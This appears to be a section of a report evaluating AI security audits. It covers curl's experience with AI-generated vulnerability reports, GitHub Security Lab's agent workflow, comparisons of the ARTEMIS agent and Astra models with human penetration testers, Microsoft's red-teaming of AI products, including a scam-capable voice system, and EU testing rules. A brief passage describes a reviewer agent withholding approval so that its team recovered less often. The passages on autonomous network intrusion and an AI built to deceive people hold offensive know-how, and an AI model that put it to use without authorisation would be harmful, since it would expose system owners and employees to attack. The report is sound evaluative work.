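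Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, tested a panel of AI reviewers on 20 papers about computer architecture, the design of processors and similar hardware. All were Wu's own past submissions and had human reviews. A model wrote 200 reviewer personas by combining 10 subfields with 20 profiles, each with its own style, focus and typical concerns. For each paper, the tool picked the reviewers whose keywords best matched it, without using any profile twice. Each reviewer assessed the whole paper independently, and the tool grouped similar comments and ranked them.

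With ten reviewers and Claude Opus 4.7, the panel raised 85% of the human reviewers' concerns on an average paper. It caught 139 of the 145 major ones (96%), but only 41% of the minor ones. Larger panels found more and also produced more to read:

| Reviewers | Human concerns found | Comments per paper | Comments that matched no human concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72% | 38 | 9 |
| 10 | 85% | 94 | 29 |

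An author who read only the ten top-ranked groups of comments would see 56% of the human concerns that the panel had caught, compared with 28% for ten groups picked at random. Wu concludes that the tool helps authors find problems before they submit a paper, but doesn't recommend it for judging other people's submissions. The panel was too harsh for that, with a negative average recommendation for 19 of the 20 papers, including all but one of those that conferences had accepted.

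The coverage figure is on the high side, because comments on related points counted as matches and Opus 4.7 also did the matching. As with threat models, the 29 unmatched comments aren't necessarily wrong.

The study did not test a panel without personas. Ten runs of a neutral prompt would also have found more than four, so the personas' share of the gain is unknown. Some evidence suggests that the reviewers' topics mattered. The panel missed 111 concerns that humans raised, and for 92 of them the tool itself diagnosed that no selected reviewer covered the topic. If this is right, the remedy is to assign a reviewer to the missing topic rather than add one with a different temperament.

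### Dividing tasks and assigning characters

The comparisons support giving reviewers separate things to check, at least when someone can specify what those things are. They offer little support for giving reviewers different personalities, such as cautious or aggressive ones. Personalities might still help a little, because no study here tested the same model on the same checks with and without them while keeping the number of calls equal.

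Dividing the work by job title isn't enough either. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three agents on competition mathematics problems. Some teams had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, while in others all three agents had the same prompt. The roles made the agents do different work, but the teams' first answers were no more accurate. Teams with roles also recovered less often from a wrong answer, because the reviewer kept withholding approval, so they submitted fewer answers and got less feedback from an evaluator that knew the solution. With one model, forcing the team to submit an answer in every cycle raised recovery from 20% to 61%, with the role prompts unchanged. A design that exists only on paper has no such evaluator, but a reviewer with the power to discard findings could do similar damage in an audit.

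Dividing a review among specialists can also miss attacks that combine several flaws. The red-team attack on the web service needed both the uploaded program and the password in the settings file. Separate reviewers might report one flaw each and rate both as moderate. Duarte and colleagues therefore added a final stage that links findings from different routes. A developer with a panel of specialists could do the same by giving a final reviewer all the findings and asking what an attacker could do by combining them.

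## AI-found vulnerability reports sent to software maintainers

Many people now point a model at someone else's open-source program and send the findings to its maintainers, who are often volunteers and usually didn't ask for an audit. A developer who runs a bad audit on their own web service mostly wastes their own time, but here the maintainers have to work out which findings are real.

Reporters rarely publish their prompts, so nobody knows how many of these reports come from a model with an expert persona. The reports therefore can't show whether a persona helps, but they are good evidence of how much work it takes to check a model's findings.

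### The hours behind a list of findings

Suppose an audit produces 50 findings, and a maintainer needs 45 minutes to check each one.

| | 20% precision | 80% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for triage | 37.5 hours | 37.5 hours |
| Real flaws | 10 | 40 |
| Time spent on false findings | 30 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Time per real flaw | 3.75 hours | 0.94 hours |

In general,

time per real flaw = time per finding ÷ precision.

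With higher precision, the maintainer still spends a week on triage but finds 40 real flaws instead of 10, and then has to fix them. The example also assumes that real and false findings take equally long to check. In practice, a maintainer may dismiss a clumsy false report in five minutes, but a plausible false report can take longer to check than a real flaw because the maintainer has to rule out every way the attack might work.

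### Poor and useful reports to curl in 2025

The data-transfer program and code library curl has an estimated 30 billion installations. In July 2025, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that 20% of the security reports submitted to curl that year were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports written by a language model (*Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg, 2025). Only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Most submissions were therefore neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities, though Stenberg suspected that AI was involved in some of those too.

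Each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. If one report in twenty is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours per real vulnerability. The upper figure is unrealistic because few reports took the maximum time, but even the lower one is eight times the 3.75 hours in the example. Some team members may have had only three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the week before Stenberg's post.

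curl was also paying for reports. Its bug bounty, a reward for reporting vulnerabilities, had brought in 81 genuine ones since 2019 and paid out over $90,000. But a sender could now produce a report with one prompt and lost almost nothing if it was wrong. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could just open new accounts. Stenberg considered charging a fee that curl would refund for proper reports, but he thought this would be hostile for an open-source project.

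That autumn, AI tools also produced findings that the maintainers liked. Stenberg (2025) recounts in *A new breed of analyzers* that the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with an AI code analyzer called ZeroPath. The team already ran several conventional analyzers continuously and fixed everything they flagged, so the length of the list was a surprise. Further lists from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of AISLE brought the total to more than 400.

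Some of the findings required knowledge from outside the code. One was that curl's code for telnet, an old protocol for remote logins, didn't follow the protocol's rules. Another was that a comment described a function's argument as optional, although leaving it out would crash the program. Stenberg adds that outdated comments can mislead such a tool because it relies on them.

The maintainers made about 50 fixes from Rogers's first list, so only about a quarter of the findings led to a change. That rate is close to the bad case in the example, but Stenberg was delighted. Few of the findings were complete nonsense, and even some that the team dismissed were informative. A mistaken observation about a minor bug can waste much less of a reader's time than an invented emergency.

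Poor reports kept arriving in the same months, even though better tools were available. Rogers and Fort used specialized tools and worked with the team, while many other senders apparently passed on whatever a chatbot had told them.

### More reports, and better ones

In January 2026, curl announced the end of its bug bounty. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that the project had received seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year. The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, but soon regretted the move. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

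By April, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). According to daily.dev's summary of that post, the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15–16%, while the number of reports had doubled again. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

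The curl project's experience alone doesn't show why the reports improved, because the bounty ended, the platform changed twice and models got better, all within a few months. But according to daily.dev, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend in a poll. curl's decision about its bounty can't explain the improvement elsewhere, so better models and tools are probably the main cause.

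Josh Aas of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group writes in the group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that if a project received reports from language models in 2025, there was a good chance that most of them were slop. In 2026, he says, a report probably points to a real bug worth looking at, although models still often misjudge how severe it is or whether an attacker could exploit it. This is his informed impression, not a measurement, but it fits curl's experience well.

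The reports improved, but the maintainers' work didn't get easier. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced 22 fixes for a single release in October. The maintainers had already needed a break in July, when they refused all vulnerability reports. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because they could work on other parts of curl again. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had brought in between 2019 and July 2025.

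### Forty-five findings and five vulnerabilities

Curl's maintainers now disagree with AI-generated reports mainly about which bugs are vulnerabilities. In May 2026, curl received an audit by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted only one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

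A larger test came in November. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source programs for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 findings that it classified as vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

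Precision is 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting all real bugs. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities. About 43% of the other reports curl received in 2026 were ordinary bugs.

The scanner may look worse in this comparison than it is. curl had recently raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified earlier in the year. The project had also fixed many flaws by then, which tends to lower any auditor's precision.

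The one completely wrong finding was potentially the most harmful, because its proposed fix would have introduced the reported vulnerability into correct code. A maintainer in a hurry could have accepted the change.

Curl would still be wrong to ignore the scanner, because a single finding can matter more than the scanner's average precision suggests. In September, an Anthropic researcher had used it to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. If someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could run its own code on their computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

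Some of the remaining disagreement could be avoidable. Curl's disclosure policy lists problems that the project doesn't normally treat as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks, most crashes caused by a malicious server, and failures that occur only when a programmer uses the library in an undocumented way. A sender could add this list to the audit prompt. This might not be enough, since models don't always follow such exclusions, but it takes very little effort.

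The policy also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words. Reports are now hundreds of lines long and often repetitive, so one clear paragraph at the top could save the maintainers time.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He considers the risk acceptable for less severe flaws because the maintainers can't handle the volume alone.

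### GitHub Security Lab's process

GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company GitHub, also uses AI agents to audit other people's software, but tries to keep the cost of false positives for itself. Peter Stöckli, one of its researchers, described the process to Zorz (2026), for *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. It has four main parts:

1. The agent lists the program's components, its entry points and what users can do. For most of these, it also records what the developers intended.
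2. It then searches for flaws in a series of small, narrow tasks.
3. A security researcher checks every finding by hand.
4. The researcher sends the maintainers a report with a proof of concept, usually from a personal account, then answers questions and helps to test the fix.

The record of intentions helps prevent false positives in which intended behavior is reported as a vulnerability. For example, a library function may be designed to run commands. Running commands is a vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach the function. A similar step might have filtered out the three Mythos findings that described documented behavior.

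The lab started with login and permission flaws, partly because Stöckli had built products for managing logins and permissions. He also finds models especially good at noticing inconsistencies, such as a page that lacks a permission check when similar pages have one.

Stöckli credits the lab's 95% fix rate to its proofs and its cooperation with maintainers. The figure doesn't mean that 95% of the agent's findings are real. If an agent produced 100 findings, a researcher rejected 80 and the maintainers fixed 19 of the other 20, the fix rate would be 95%, even though only about 20% of the agent's findings were real.

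Checking candidate vulnerabilities before disclosure may take a lot of human work. In slides presented in 2026, GitHub reported more than 800 candidates in triage and more than 20 that the lab had already disclosed. The 800 were still awaiting a decision, so the figures don't mean that most of them were false. But at 45 minutes each, checking them would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person.

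*How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) reports results from a version of the agent for phone apps. One of the flaws was in the Wikipedia app, which checked only how a web address ended, so an address such as evil-wikipedia.org passed. An attacker could take over a user's login if the user tapped one link (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities*).

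Kevin Stubbings, who built this version, found that the model was better at spotting bugs than at judging their importance. It kept reporting minor problems after he had told it not to. It also missed circumstances that made an attack harmless, such as when an attacker could change a file in the phone's shared storage but the app silently used its own internal copy. Pogorelec doesn't count the findings that reviewers rejected, so the 24 successes don't show the model's precision.

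### Shorter prompts and separate checks

Stöckli also told Zorz that models can now be "overprompted". Older models needed more instructions for the same task, but too many can restrict a newer model's creativity. The lab therefore tests prompts against each other and discards any added instruction that shows no benefit. It hasn't published figures for this, but the remark is consistent with the experiment on Conduit, where extra information about the program often came with fewer confirmed flaws.

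By the same rule, a developer would keep a persona in a prompt only if it measurably improved the results, and a small improvement would take many runs to detect. But a one-sentence role is unlikely to restrict a model nearly as much as pages of instructions, so the developer has little reason to worry about leaving it in.

OpenSSF's advice is consistent with this. Its announcement of the guide for developers recommends starting with a short prompt to a reasonably good model, with a hint about where to look. The announcement doesn't mention expert roles, and David Wheeler, who wrote it, has elsewhere advised programmers not to rely on them.

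The guide divides the work after an audit into removing duplicates, validating the findings, triaging them, fixing the flaws and checking the fixes. Removing duplicates first makes sense because people may otherwise validate the same flaw several times. The lab has also used its agent to sort alerts from conventional code scanners, which GitHub says uncovered about 30 real vulnerabilities, so people don't have to do all the triage themselves.

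A model can also suggest fixes, which could save maintainers some time, but Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* collects evidence that people still need to check them carefully. On PatchBench, a test with 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, the best agent correctly fixed 59%, and 67 flaws were not fixed by any agent.

A study by 1Password found an even lower success rate of 26% for complex fixes. Critics objected that some of its prompts had told the agents to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden testing. The critics counted 86% of the patches as blocking the attack supplied with the task, but a patch can block one attack and leave the underlying flaw in place. For curl, a few of the patches suggested by the OSS Scanner were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes needed human work.

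### What a required proof of concept changes

A maintainer can refuse to read any report that lacks a proof of concept. The sender then has to build one before anyone else spends time on the finding.

In *Agentic Discovery and Validation of Android App Vulnerabilities* (2025), an AI system called A2 reported 136 vulnerabilities in 169 apps, and its own checking step rejected 29 as false. Of the 107 that remained, 104 were real, but A2 could build a working attack for only 57 of those. A rule requiring a working attack with every report would have excluded the other 47, or 45% of the real flaws. The models in A2 are more than a year old, and current ones are probably better at building attacks.

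In the example with 50 findings and 20% precision, suppose that the sender can prove real flaws at A2's rate and can't prove any of the false ones. The maintainer would then receive five or six reports. If running a prepared proof takes 15 minutes, triage would take less than two hours instead of 37.5, but four or five real flaws would go unreported. The sender would have to try to prove all 50 findings. At an hour each, that would take 50 hours, which is more than the maintainer saves, but the work would fall on the person who chose to run the audit and who can drop the weakest findings.

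Stenberg writes that building a proof used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. Requiring a proof therefore deters careless senders less than it once did. It still helps the maintainer, because a program that runs and fails as described is much quicker to check than a long argument.

Proof that a bug occurs also doesn't show that it matters. Each of the OSS Scanner's 45 findings came with a way to reproduce it, but curl still classified most of them as ordinary bugs. Some current reports include a working demonstration that depends on a combination of options nobody is likely to use, so hardly any user is at risk.

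For a design that exists only on paper, nobody can run a proof at all. The developer could build a small prototype of the risky part, but some flaws would be hard to demonstrate even on the finished system. Here are four possible flaws in the small web service:

| Flaw | Difficulty with a proof | Evidence that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| The service keeps no record of who deletes a shared file | The harm appears only in a later dispute | A description of a dispute that the owner couldn't settle |
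| Staff reset passwords over the phone | The attack would mean deceiving an employee | The questions that staff ask, and where a stranger could find the answers |
| Uploads and the database share one disk | The problem may appear only with many users | A calculation: 1,000 users with 1 GB each would overfill a 500 GB disk |
| Support staff can open customers' files | A test can show that they can, but not that they shouldn't | The company's rule on access |

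A team that automatically discarded findings without a working attack would lose all four. For a design review, it makes more sense to require the best evidence possible for each type of flaw, and to have whoever runs the audit collect it before passing the finding on.

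## AI agents and human security testers compared

A working proof of concept shows that a reported flaw is real, but not what a human tester would have found in the same time. Finding that out requires having people and AI agents attack the same system. Few such tests exist because they are expensive, and risky if others depend on the system.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

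In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran their comparison on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid $2,000 each to ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. Many of the ten had already discovered critical flaws in widely used applications, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, a summary by Gray Swan, a company that took part in the study. Each tester had a student-level account and could do up to ten hours of active work.

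The researchers gave the same job to six existing AI agents and to ARTEMIS, which they built for the study. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which can work at once. One module writes an expert prompt for each task, and another tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The expert prompts are more than personas because they also suggest tools and ways of working. The researchers didn't test ARTEMIS without these prompts.

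Every participant's score was a sum over their valid findings:

score = sum of (technical complexity + severity weight).

The severity weight is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. Complexity reflects how hard the flaw is to detect and exploit, and testers lost some complexity points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. They lost no points for false findings.

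| Tester | Valid findings | Share of submissions that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Average of the ten people | 6.9 | 97% | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that combined several models beat nine of the ten human testers. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings. GPT-5 alone beat five people when run in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex tool and none in a third harness, so the harness made a large difference. Three of the other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

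Lin and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which scored below the average human tester, at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched each run to stop it if something went wrong.

People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten people found that they could control a Windows machine through a remote-control web page that required no password. ARTEMIS, which handled graphical pages badly, reported two minor configuration problems on the same kind of device and moved on. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the people got into. Modern browsers would not load its login page because of its outdated encryption, so the people gave up, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line.

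The researchers then picked four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours on each, at five levels of hint. It found every flaw at least once, but succeeded in only 8 of the 20 attempts. With the two vaguest levels of hint, it succeeded in only one of eight attempts. So ARTEMIS could exploit these flaws but had trouble noticing them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly reports that most of the newer agents it tested did much better at attacking web applications once they knew which addresses were vulnerable.

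The test was easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and let through actions that they would normally have blocked. But professional tests usually last one or two weeks, so ten hours may have been too short for the people to show what they could do. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once and only ten people took part, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat.

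### Comparisons with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on a live network with 2026 models. The closest substitutes are contests and simulated networks.

The training company Hack The Box ran a contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025, in which 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted the same 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio was only 1.69, probably because the full human field included many weak teams. The best AI teams were three to four times faster, but the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32. People supervised the AI teams (Help Net Security, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*), so the contest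 compared people using agents with people working without them.

The security companies Wiz and Irregular tested agents without such a team around them. Agents did worse when they had to search a set of websites than when someone pointed them at a target, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. SC Media quotes the researchers as saying that, without a set starting point, the agents jumped between sites and were less likely to investigate each promising lead in depth. On one task where an agent got stuck, a human tester recognized the dead ends and changed approach. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies that found agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack.

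The newest models appear to have largely overcome this. The UK's AI Security Institute tracked models' progress on a simulated corporate network up to February 2026, when the best run completed 22 of 32 steps. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for the work completed in that run and 14 hours for all 32 steps. In December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the better code auditors on Conduit, failed every time.

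Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a median cost of about $168 per successful attack for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also lists the conditions that made the attack easier: the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The article disputes the claim that a model did in five hours what took people five months, because the five months were spent building the network and no human attackers tried to break into it.

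### The argument for replacing a red team

These results suggest that an AI agent can now outperform many human testers, at least when nobody is defending the system. To conclude that an audit by a model can replace a red team, one needs more than that:

1. The audit finds what a human team would find.
2. The flaws it misses are not concentrated among the most serious ones.
3. The owner can use its findings without having an expert check them.
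4. The value of a red team lies in its list of findings.

The argument also depends on what "audit" means. ARTEMIS and the Astra models attacked running systems, but in a persona audit the model usually only reads a design or its code. XBOW, which sells automated attacks on live websites, calls a model "a brain without a body" in *Mythos for Offensive Security*. It concedes that auditing source code relies mostly on the model, but says that a live test also needs tools the model can control precisely.

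Many of the flaws on the university network were unchanged default passwords, outdated software, and services open to everyone. The design might say that every server has its own strong password, so an audit of the design would rightly find no flaw even if one server still had its default password. Finding that flaw requires trying the default password on the server itself.

Zero Energy is an even clearer example. According to Thesis9, experts had reviewed the security of its design and the builders had done threat modeling, but the models still found a way in. The setup mistake can't have been in the design the experts reviewed, because nobody intended it. If a review by real experts doesn't remove the need to test the finished system by attacking it, there is little reason to expect that a review by a model told to act as an expert would.

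Attacking a system can also miss problems that reading its design would reveal. For example, a tester with ten hours might never notice that the small web service keeps no record of who deletes a shared file.

### Finding what a human team would find

The evidence for the first premise is now fairly good for agents that attack. Human testers also find fewer flaws than one might expect. Together, the ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws, most of which were found by only one or two people. The best tester found 13 (27%) and the average tester about 7 (14%). Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group doubts that human researchers would do better than AI at reducing the number of vulnerabilities in software.

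But the premise is about a human team with several members. One run of ARTEMIS produced nine valid findings, far fewer than the team's 49. The fair comparison would be ten runs against ten people. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) found that repeated runs of one testing agent raised its coverage substantially, even though the agent remembered nothing between runs. Whether ten runs would find the same flaws as ten people is unknown. It depends on how many of the human findings are like the remote-control page, which eight people found and neither version of ARTEMIS recognized.

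The premise is much weaker for a persona audit of a design, because the model sees only a description. Better models will find more of the flaws that appear there, but no model can find a changed setting that isn't in the description.

### The seriousness of what an audit misses

Coverage weights all flaws equally. Suppose the web service has nine minor flaws and one that lets anyone download the database. An audit that finds only the nine minor flaws has 90% coverage, even though an attacker could still download the database.

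Five of the nine valid findings by the better version of ARTEMIS were critical, compared with about two in five of the human findings. Its misses are more worrying, because three of the four missed flaws that the researchers chose for the hint trials were critical and the fourth was high severity. The researchers may have chosen serious flaws because they were more interesting, so this doesn't prove that ARTEMIS missed serious flaws more often than minor ones. Tests on paper designs are also a reason for concern, because older models were weakest on expert-level threats.

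Newer models have weakened this objection for running systems. Taking over a well-protected network is a serious result, and models that operate graphical pages well should no longer miss a flaw like the remote-control page. But a successful attack shows that a model found one route, while the owner wants to close all of them, and Zero Energy has no list of the others.

In a study by the security company Cobalt, 78% of respondents said that fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities, and 47% preferred a mix of automation and people. The study was based on surveys of around 450 cybersecurity professionals in 2025 and 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports on it in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, but that headline is misleading. The 9% is the share of organizations that rely entirely on AI automation for testing, down from 29% a year earlier, and an organization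 can trust a tool without relying on it alone.

Cobalt sells penetration testing by people, so these results suit its business. The surveys also relied on respondents' accounts and didn't count missed flaws. Respondents can learn that a tool missed a flaw if a human tester finds it later, but not if the tester misses it too. The report appeared in June, months before the Astra results. The fall from 29% to 9% is too large to be chance if the two samples were comparable, but it reflects buyers' experience with the products of 2025 and early 2026 more than what the best models can do now.

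### Using the findings without an expert

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), published by CyberScoop in November 2026, gives a very different account. Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, set out to find a vulnerability with two free AI models. One of the models helped him choose the kind of target, and he settled on a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. He then followed instructions that he often didn't understand. After six hours he had found, tested and reported a flaw that could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. A security company confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received an official vulnerability number.

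Otto's experience shows that a beginner can find one real flaw, which is consistent with the survey respondents' complaint that tools miss flaws. Experts were still involved, because other people validated his report. We don't know how many beginners spend six hours this way and find nothing or report a flaw that isn't real. Still, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that Otto wasn't just lucky. In its research, most participants who had eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025 couldn't solve the hard hacking challenges. People without expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents.

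The main argument for using findings without human review is that some models check their own. Cloudflare reports that Claude Mythos Preview writes a program to trigger a suspected bug, runs it, and revises its theory if the attempt fails. This removes many false findings, but not all. ARTEMIS also tried to reproduce its findings, yet it reported that a default password had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page.

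Companies that use the newer models still check the results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of findings were false when the security company Palo Alto Networks used Mythos and two other models on its products. The networking company Cisco wrote that frontier models are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". That is too strong for a rate of 30%, because a list of mostly real findings is still useful. But someone who can't tell which findings are false may spend days fixing things that weren't broken. In *AI pentesting in 2026*, a survey by a vendor of testing tools, 51 of 156 responses named false or invented findings as the biggest frustration.

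The need for checking also affects the cost comparison. At the hourly rates in the ARTEMIS study, a valid finding cost about $30 from the GPT-5 version and $87 from the average person. If an expert at $60 an hour has to check all 11 of the agent's findings, and the owner accepts the human findings as they are, the agent loses its advantage once a check takes longer than about half an hour. (This uses a tester's wage, and a testing firm would charge more.)

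Newer models have strengthened this premise for flaws that a model can demonstrate on a running system, but less so for judgments of severity. For example, curl's maintainers reclassified most of the reported vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. When a model reviews a design on paper, it has nothing to run, so the design's owner has only the model's reasoning to rely on.

### What people add to the list

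The fourth premise is about what the owner wants, so better models don't affect whether it is true. It is false, for example, if a company wants to know whether its staff would notice an intruder, because a design audit doesn't include an intrusion for them to detect.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping human testers. It comes from Microsoft, whose red team had tested more than 100 AI models and applications by October 2024. The team uses its own tool, PyRIT, to generate attacks, run them at scale and score the responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people are still needed to decide which risks matter, to design attacks that combine several parts of a system and to define new kinds of harm. They also found models unreliable as judges in specialized fields such as medicine and cybersecurity,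 and they rely on human testers to assess how a chatbot treats someone in distress or how a response would come across in another culture.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their experience and did not run an experiment that gave people and automated systems the same task. Their account also concerns AI products, where a tester often has to decide whether a sentence is harmful. Testers don't need emotional intelligence to establish that the web service shows one user's files to another. Part of the account is also out of date, because the Astra models designed attacks on a whole network without help, which was one of the jobs that Bullwinkel and colleagues reserved for people.

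In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how the AI industry uses the term "red-teaming" and found little agreement on what it involves. They argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A weak human red-teaming exercise is therefore a poor standard for judging an expert-persona audit, and an owner who would otherwise buy such an exercise may lose little by using the audit instead.

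The more useful question is which human contributions an agent could make if it had the right tools and access.

**Unstated context.** A human tester might ask an administrator why an old server is still running and learn that the payroll depends on it. An agent could ask by email, or search the company's messages and tickets. Some of the missing context can clearly be supplied, since Palo Alto's rate of false findings fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. But when the AI Security Institute used agents to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human work gave more conclusive and usable results. An agent also can't look up a rule that no one has written down, and it may not know to ask about it.

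**Staff and procedures.** Red teams often test whether an employee will reset a password for a stranger on the phone. The ARTEMIS study prohibited deceiving staff, so it didn't compare agents with humans on this task. Language models are technically capable of it. In one Microsoft test, the team connected a model to speech software and built a system that could try to scam people in conversation. The bigger obstacle is that an owner may not want an agent to try this on employees, because restoring a backup can't undo the harm a conversation can do. Physical entry, such as walking through an unlocked door, still requires a person or a robot, and a robot would be easy to recognize.

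**New attack goals.** The Astra models devised their own methods, but the institute gave them the goal. Microsoft's team starts by asking what damage a system could cause and then works backwards to possible attacks. On the web service, most testers would try to read other people's files. A more imaginative one might realize that criminals could use the service to distribute stolen films under the company's name. A model can also suggest such goals when asked, and it would probably suggest many, since models list a wide range of threats when they review designs. No comparison has measured whether its suggestions would include the goals that matter most and that nobody had thought of.

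**Accountability.** If a human tester damages a system or overlooks something obvious, the owner can question them, complain to their employer or sue. An agent can keep a more complete record of its actions than a person can, which helps establish what happened, but it can't bear the consequences. A company that runs the agent can, by signing the report and insuring the work. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep someone responsible for the test, but not necessarily to have people do most of the testing.

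### Who may test a European bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires banks and other firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. In these tests, a red team imitates the methods of real attackers on the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. A design audit can't meet this requirement, whether a person or a language model performs it.

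The act also requires testers to have proven expertise in red-teaming, insurance against misconduct and negligence, and either certification or a formal code of conduct. The largest banks have to hire testers from outside. A more detailed regulation, Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years of experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks, and afterwards the red team and the bank's defenders review the attack together.

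An AI agent can't meet these conditions by itself, however well it attacks. The rules don't stop qualified testers from using agents as tools, and the agents might end up doing most of the work. The act is more flexible about routine testing. Its list of suitable tests includes scanning software and source code reviews, so a bank could use a model's audit there, as long as an independent party carries out the testing.
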